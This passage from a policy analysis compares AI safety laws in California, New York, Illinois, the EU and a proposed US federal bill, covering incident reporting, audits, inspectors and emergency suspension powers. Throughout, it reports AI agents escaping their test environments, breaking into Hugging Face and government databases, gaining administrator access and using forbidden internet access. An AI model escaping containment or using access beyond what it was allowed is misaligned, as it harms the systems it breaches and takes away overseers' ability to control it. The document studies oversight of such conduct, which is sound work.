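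The engineer in the example may be the state's only other source of information. The act protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the billing system would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and does not clearly cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. The July version of the bill had also covered contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that reduced the number of people protected.

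A large developer must give qualifying employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell anyone who uses it each month what it has done in response. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal.

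### The first year

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July was the law's first serious test. According to Pho, state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Wiener now thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law. SB 1047 would have required reports of events that raised the risk of serious harm, even if the harm had not occurred, so OpenAI might have had to report the intrusion to the state within 72 hours of discovering it. But no deadline would have helped during the weeks when OpenAI's staff missed or misread the warnings.

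California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to other laws. His office opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It announced a subpoena for more information at the end of that month in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

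The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases that held health information and one that gave the agents administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report one of those episodes only if it injured someone or met the deception test.

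Bonta also accuses the company of obstruction. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even the state's chief legal officer obtained little by subpoena, and the Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

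The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. One advantage of the older laws is that they allow the injunction Bonta is seeking, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models. Under SB 53, the state can seek only fines, and no such fine is publicly known.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published six days before the lawsuit, is the fullest defense of the law's design. It argues that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose them, and public bodies check the claims.

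Ziosi and colleagues say the checking still needs a good deal of work. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Basic choices remain open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Official figures will come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general are due to issue their first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers. Some of the contributors now have a more direct interest in the subject, as one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

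### Can a company bind itself with a weak plan?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that it turns voluntary promises into legal duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings says later AI policy will need the information that disclosure provides.

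A dispute over OpenAI's recent models shows that published promises can have some force. In May OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. It promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations.

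OpenAI says it is confident it has complied. It tested the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber capabilities. But according to the Midas Project, that policy does not cover loss of control, the danger that the July incident had just demonstrated. The allegation looks serious because the act requires a company to follow its framework and to summarize the assessments made under it. The group could make this allegation only because OpenAI had published specific commitments. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million.

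The same dispute exposes the law's main weakness, which is that companies choose the rules they then have to follow, as Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini. An analysis for the California Assembly in July 2025 had already noted that the bill set no specific standards for safety plans. One company might promise to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a test of biological weapons knowledge, while a competitor promises to "take appropriate measures". If both then released equally dangerous models that scored above that level, the first would have broken the law and the second probably would not have, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to be vague. OpenAI could also drop its risk tiers if it published the change and a reason within 30 days.

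Journalists, customers and recruits can compare the companies' frameworks, which should restrain this somewhat, but concern for reputation alone is unlikely to make a company accept a long delay. SB 53 therefore lets each company decide how strictly to limit its own conduct.

The case for disclosure as a source of evidence is stronger, although the first year supported it less than it should have. Lawmakers learned about the July intrusion because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI chose to disclose it. They learned about the other losses of control largely through later disclosures and Bonta's investigation. Broadening the definition of a reportable incident to include escapes that injure nobody would fix much of this with little burden on the companies.

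### New York and Illinois

Two other states have enacted laws on the same model. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025 and Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' definitions, duties and enforcement are nearly identical.

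New York's law differs mainly in how soon developers must report an incident and who receives the information. Developers will have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department has long examined banks and insurers, so it is probably better suited to the work than a disaster agency. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The law is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

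Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent third-party audits, a requirement that California had dropped with SB 1047. An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But if the auditor only compares the company's conduct with that framework, a company that follows a weak one will pass.

These differences may matter outside the two states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to meet the strictest common standard wherever they operate, because running a separate safety program for each state makes little sense. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as a route to a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism". Its support is understandable, since published safety frameworks leave the company to write most of its own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, with similar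 bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### What California proposed in November

By September Newsom wanted more than disclosure, and he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting recommendations with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations on November 18.

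| Job | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| See | Published frameworks and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Transparency into automated AI research as well |
| Set standards | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Verify | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
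| Stop | No power | Immediate shutdown in an emergency; power to cap recursive self-improvement |
| Learn from incidents | Reports mostly after death, injury or catastrophe | Expanded reporting and verified plans for containing a model |

A state baseline would answer the objection about weak plans, because every company would have to meet the same minimum, however vague its own plan. Testing during training and development would also cover models that a company never releases, like the one behind most of the July attack. Newsom intends to use private assessors for the testing. He told agencies to speed up work under two recently signed laws: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

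The shutdown power will be of little use if the state learns of an incident too late, as it would have been in July. An order also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Legislators would have to decide what proof of an emergency the state needs and how quickly a company could challenge an order in court.

The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. That definition clearly covers fully automated work but is hard to apply when people are still involved. Models already speed up research at the leading companies, and a developer could have one person approve each step and argue that the work still had human input. A baseline for "all AI companies" is also hard to reconcile with the reasons Newsom gave for the 2024 veto, since it could burden firms whose products pose no catastrophic risk. The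 state could avoid that by basing the duties on what a model can do.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. Lawmakers introduced the first bills on December 7. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines two of them in detail and strongly endorses Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 as a fix for SB 53.

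The other, SB 27, goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that developers may devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and impose a delay before a new model can help build the next one, similar to the 14-day delay Anthropic has promised. Officials could eventually limit how fast capabilities advance. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta appeared at the launch with the bill's sponsor, State Senator Josh Becker. Mowshowitz supports this bill too, but says that a year ago the risk of clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement would have been reason enough to oppose it.

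Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models.

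## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office already has some of the powers that California's officials proposed in November. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and it enforces the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in all 27 member states. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most capable models and to test the models itself. The Commission can fine these companies and tell them to withdraw a model from the European market.

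Most of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and sets the strictest requirements for those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use them or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A gradual loss of human influence, which falls outside California's law, could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe.

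### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51 of the act, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its training data and how many people and businesses use it.

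The European threshold is a tenth of California's. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of that size would cost about $14 million. Europe also has no revenue test, so a start-up that California exempts from writing a safety framework has all the duties in Europe. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, without a new act, which partly answers the complaint that a fixed number soon becomes obsolete.

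Under Article 52, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but only on the basis of what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

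The provider, the act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market, then has four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it from theft and attack.

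None of this amounts to prior approval. A company may release a model while officials are still reading its paperwork.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a risk or how much risk is too much, so a voluntary Code of Practice provides more detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the groups responsible for the Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

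A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, much as in California, but the Code specifies more of its contents. The framework must address help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The company must state in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. Companies can still write weak plans, because each chooses its own acceptable level of risk, but this is less of a problem than under SB 53.

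The Code is much stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

Other parts of the Code concern management. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who gives independent assurance, and to provide these people with money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret this commitment, and includes a checklist. It appeared more than a year after the Code, which suggests that officials still have to turn much of the text into something they can check.

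When the duties took effect in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the act. The leading Chinese developers had not signed either.

Signing the Code mainly makes it easier for a company to predict whether the Commission will find it compliant, because the Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. A company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show under Article 55 that it has "alternative adequate means", and cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the Commission. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.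 Meta is still bound by the act despite refusing to sign.

### From a question to a withdrawal

In a published answer on the Commission's enforcement powers, the AI Office calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers when talks are not enough.

The Commission's first formal step is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for a company's safety documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the request's purpose and set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The British and American testing institutes have no comparable right to information from companies.

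If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the company's answers were insufficient. The Commission may demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

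Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to add safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article also lets it demand compliance with the act's general duties, such as documentation, but not with the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission therefore seems to need a completed evaluation before it can order a particular safeguard, though the article does not expressly require one for withdrawal. The company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case.

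As a last step, the Commission can fine a company under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the company preliminary findings and hear its defense. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

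The act sets no timetable for moving from one step to the next, and the Commission enforces even a request for withdrawal through a fine. This procedure suits a company that neglects its tests over many months, but it would work poorly for a model that officials thought might cause a catastrophe that week.

### How the scientific panel raises an alert

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the AI Office and can urge it to act. It is separate from the United Nations' scientific panel. The Commission announced the experts' appointment on June 1 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, chairs the panel, and its members include Bengio and Samwald. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from having a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

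Article 90 allows the panel to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Members can begin preparing an alert at any time. They must set out the facts and their reasons, and a majority of the panel, 31 of the 60, must agree. The AI Office then informs the board of member states and may use any of its powers to investigate, but is not obliged to.

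The panel's weakness is its limited access to evidence. A member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request disproportionate or fears a leak. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid. In July the panel could have reacted to OpenAI's disclosure, but it had no independent way to learn of the escape beforehand.

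According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the experts held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself.

### The first four months of enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the digital omnibus, which postponed many of its rules. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the compliance deadline is now December 2027 for certain high-risk uses of AI and August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. Their developers' duties had applied since August 2025, and the power to enforce those duties took effect a year later, as planned.

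The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers got no safety request because the office had already been in close contact with them.

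The summer's escapes were the AI Office's first real test. Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office sent formal requests in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

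*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI by then. The Commission has been slower, but it is using powers that nobody had tried before August.

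Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of it from a corporate blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the act. Both can be true if the notice did not come before the blog post.

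A larger dispute is whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, and both escapes happened during testing. Lawyers told Euronews that the act therefore does not cover them. The Commission has some arguments that it does. Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an introductory passage of the act that denies systemic-risk models the exception for purely internal use. Under its *General FAQ*, using a model internally for work that is essential to a product the company sells can also count as placing the model on the market.

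An unreleased model that helps run ChatGPT for European customers could therefore fall under the act. The case is weaker for a model that OpenAI used only for research. The introductory passages of an EU law also do not override its articles. If the companies win this argument, the AI Office will have much less power over the models that caused the trouble in July than over the products already on sale.

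### Objections from both sides

The most serious practical complaint is that the office has too few staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third of the number of technical staff at Britain's institute. The office can hire outside experts, and the companies have to do most of the testing themselves. But 36 people cannot repeat many of those tests, so they have to accept many of the companies' results without checking them.

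In November, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. According to Uuk, the groups wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers if the companies' answers are inadequate. Checking would require more money and staff, but no change in the law.

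Technical standards have also been slow to arrive. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, so businesses want the standards before enforcement starts. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Virkkunen was already pressing the standards bodies in September 2025 to be ready. The lack of standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Code fills the gap for general-purpose models, but Meta and other companies that have not signed it have little more than the few lines of Article 55 to go by.

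Other critics think the industry had too much say in the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that AI developers had attended special workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access. The drafters did need to hear from developers, the only organizations that had tested advanced models at scale. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, but companies may still have won important concessions, such as the provision that lets each developer choose its own acceptable level of risk.

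European companies have objected to the cost. In July 2025, the heads of several dozen of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If compliance cost €5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer with sales of €500 million and 0.01% for one with €50 billion. But very few European companies train models above the threshold, and many more build products on other companies' models. These businesses gain a right to documentation, and they can complain about a developer that breaks the rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The November letter argues that enforcement would benefit European companies overall, but whether it would depends on costs that nobody has measured well.

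### Restraining foreign developers through the market

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. European officials cannot inspect a data center in Texas, so their influence depends on the companies' wish to sell to about 450 million Europeans. Global firms often follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a business is more expensive, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect.

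The effect should be fairly strong for rules about how a company builds a model. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it protects the weights better or tests more thoroughly to comply with EU rules, everyone benefits. Rules about release spread less well. A company can withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, which would not protect Europeans from a pathogen that somebody on another continent made using the model.

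The size of the EU market also limits what the EU can get companies to do. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue earns $10 billion of it in the EU. The maximum fine of $1.5 billion equals about 55 days of its EU sales. If the company expected only one fine and cared only about revenue, it would rather pay than spend longer than that without a model that brought in most of those sales. The Commission could fine it again, and could eventually threaten the whole $10 billion. These threats give the company ample reason to pay for evaluations, security and incident reports, but they may not be enough to make it accept a long delay that it thinks would give a rival the global lead.

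The American export controls in June suggest that restricting some customers can occasionally take a model off the market worldwide. A European order would be less likely to do so, because blocking a whole region is easier than checking each user's nationality.

The EU's control of its market gives it little power over a developer that does not need European customers. A company in California could use an unreleased model to automate its research, or a Chinese developer could publish weights that people in Europe download before anyone objects. Virkkunen is also seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and has warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

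## The FRONTIER Act: a federal office with power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model, including one that a company uses only internally. It would also set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, make the largest developers hire government-licensed inspectors, and override state disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to put CAISI into statute, introduced the act on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. As of September, the bill had not advanced beyond referral to two committees.

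Obernolte and Trahan had published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June. They rewrote much of it over the next seven weeks, and in November Trahan's office announced more changes.

### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. It divides developers into three tiers by revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of the tiers below it.

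| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed inspector |

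A company moves up a tier only if it crosses both thresholds. As in California, a start-up that spent billions on a secret model and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. The Secretary could still suspend its model, but would have to learn of the danger some other way.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must take improvements in training methods into account, but these improvements are a reason to lower the thresholds, which only Congress could do.

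The act defines catastrophic risk almost as the state laws do, with the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably exempts most military uses. It has no separate category for extinction.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering much the same subjects as under SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the Act would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A company could no longer satisfy the law with a promise to "take appropriate measures" if the federal minimum required more.

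An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The company would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems the auditor needs, but it could forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

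The rules on incidents go well beyond California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control both count, even if nobody has been hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

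On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion at Hugging Face, but probably not much sooner than it disclosed it, because the 72 hours would have started only once the company understood what its agents had done. The legal duty to report would have helped more in late May, when OpenAI's staff noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. If that had counted as a loss of control, having to report it would have given someone a reason to ask what else the agent was doing.

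Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that withheld an incident report for 30 days would risk $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could bring their own cases.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public send the Under Secretary a confidential report of an incident. But it does not protect employees who do so from dismissal and, unlike SB 53, does not require companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no avenue to report violations, which is slightly too strong because employees could also send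 the Under Secretary confidential reports.

### What an independent verification organization does

The annual audit checks whether a company followed its plan. For very large developers, the bill adds a second inspector, an independent verification organization (IVO), to judge whether the plan is good enough. An IVO is a private body that the Under Secretary licenses and the developer hires.

An applicant for a license must submit a plan describing the tests and measurements it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and who would do the work. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. An exception applies if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended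 an adequate remedy that the developer then ignored, which gives an IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds.

The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would cover models the company had never released. Unlike the researchers who reviewed the July incident for OpenAI, it would have a right to any access reasonably necessary for its assessment, and would have to describe in its report any material limit on that access.

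IVOs must report at least every six months. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees the findings. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that response is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

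The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it draws on specialists with more expertise and capacity than the government has, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. CAISI's difficulties show that the government does lack expertise, but it is a separate question whether an inspector can stay independent of a company that pays it. The bill also gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would accept work that might expose them to a trillion-dollar claim without some protection, but this much protection leaves the threat of losing their license as nearly the only thing keeping them careful.

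A developer could also reject an IVO's advice. The July text penalizes a company that refuses access, files no response or misrepresents what it has done, but it does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations or meet the safety benchmark. Suppose an IVO found that a company's protection against theft was poor and would probably remain so for a year. The company could reply that it disagreed, publish a redacted summary and continue as before. Unless the Under Secretary filled this gap by regulation, the government could compel a change only through an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

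### An emergency order from referral to appeal

A very large developer might use an unreleased model to maintain its own computer systems. If its IVO concludes on May 3 that the model has repeatedly escaped its controls, can take over the software that runs power stations, and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and by May 6 at the latest.

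The Secretary has no deadline for acting on the referral and may decide to do nothing. If the Secretary does act, the first step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time. The order can suspend training, release or internal use, or restrict them more narrowly, for example by requiring the company to disconnect the model from the internet. It also applies to modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

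Suppose the Secretary serves the order on May 7. It takes effect at once and can last up to 45 days, until June 21. The company has ten days to request an expedited hearing. If it does so on May 10, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by June 9. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The company has a right to see the information behind the order.

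The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if that is earlier than its original expiry date, so a decision on June 9 would end it on June 16. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and the facts behind it. A final order issued on June 10 would last 90 days, until September 8. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

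The company could challenge the Secretary's evidence in court only after the final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would have exclusive jurisdiction and ten days to set a schedule. The suspension would stay in force in the meantime unless the court decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which courts usually defer to an agency's technical judgment. An appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit.

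Developers have most reason to dislike the ban on earlier review. A company could lose the use of its best model for 45 days without any judge looking at the evidence. If the Secretary then let the order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could ever review it. The ban has an exception for constitutional claims, and a company's lawyers would surely try to find one. The ban's advantage is speed, since a judge who blocked the order on its first day, while still learning what the model did, could defeat its purpose.

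The government could also run out of time. If the company waited until May 17 to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the decision would come on June 16, leaving five days for the final order. A final order is valid only if a provisional one is still in effect, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the suspension could therefore end even if the model was just as dangerous.

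The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not repeat the June export controls on Anthropic's models if they gave catastrophe as a substantial reason, though they could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason.

How often the Secretary could use the power depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a risk of harm rather than the harm itself. Read literally, the definition covers a model that today carries a material chance of killing 51 people next year, so the Secretary could act on a dangerous capability before any attack or escape had begun. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add some meaning, and that Congress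 meant a disaster about to happen. On that reading, the Secretary might be able to act only when it was too late to do much against a fast cyberattack.

### The cost of defying an order

A developer that ignored a provisional order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would be a separate violation. For one continuing violation over the whole 45 days, the maximum is

45 × $10 million = $450 million.

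To count as very large, a developer must have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months. The fine would be 4.5% of that minimum. Spending $10 billion over that period averages about $9.1 million a day, so disobeying would roughly double the daily development costs of the smallest developer in the tier.

The leading companies are much bigger than that. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If an order switched off a model that earned a tenth of that, obeying would cost $13.7 million a day, more than the fine. A company that believed it was weeks from a decisive lead over its rivals would have even less reason to worry about $450 million.

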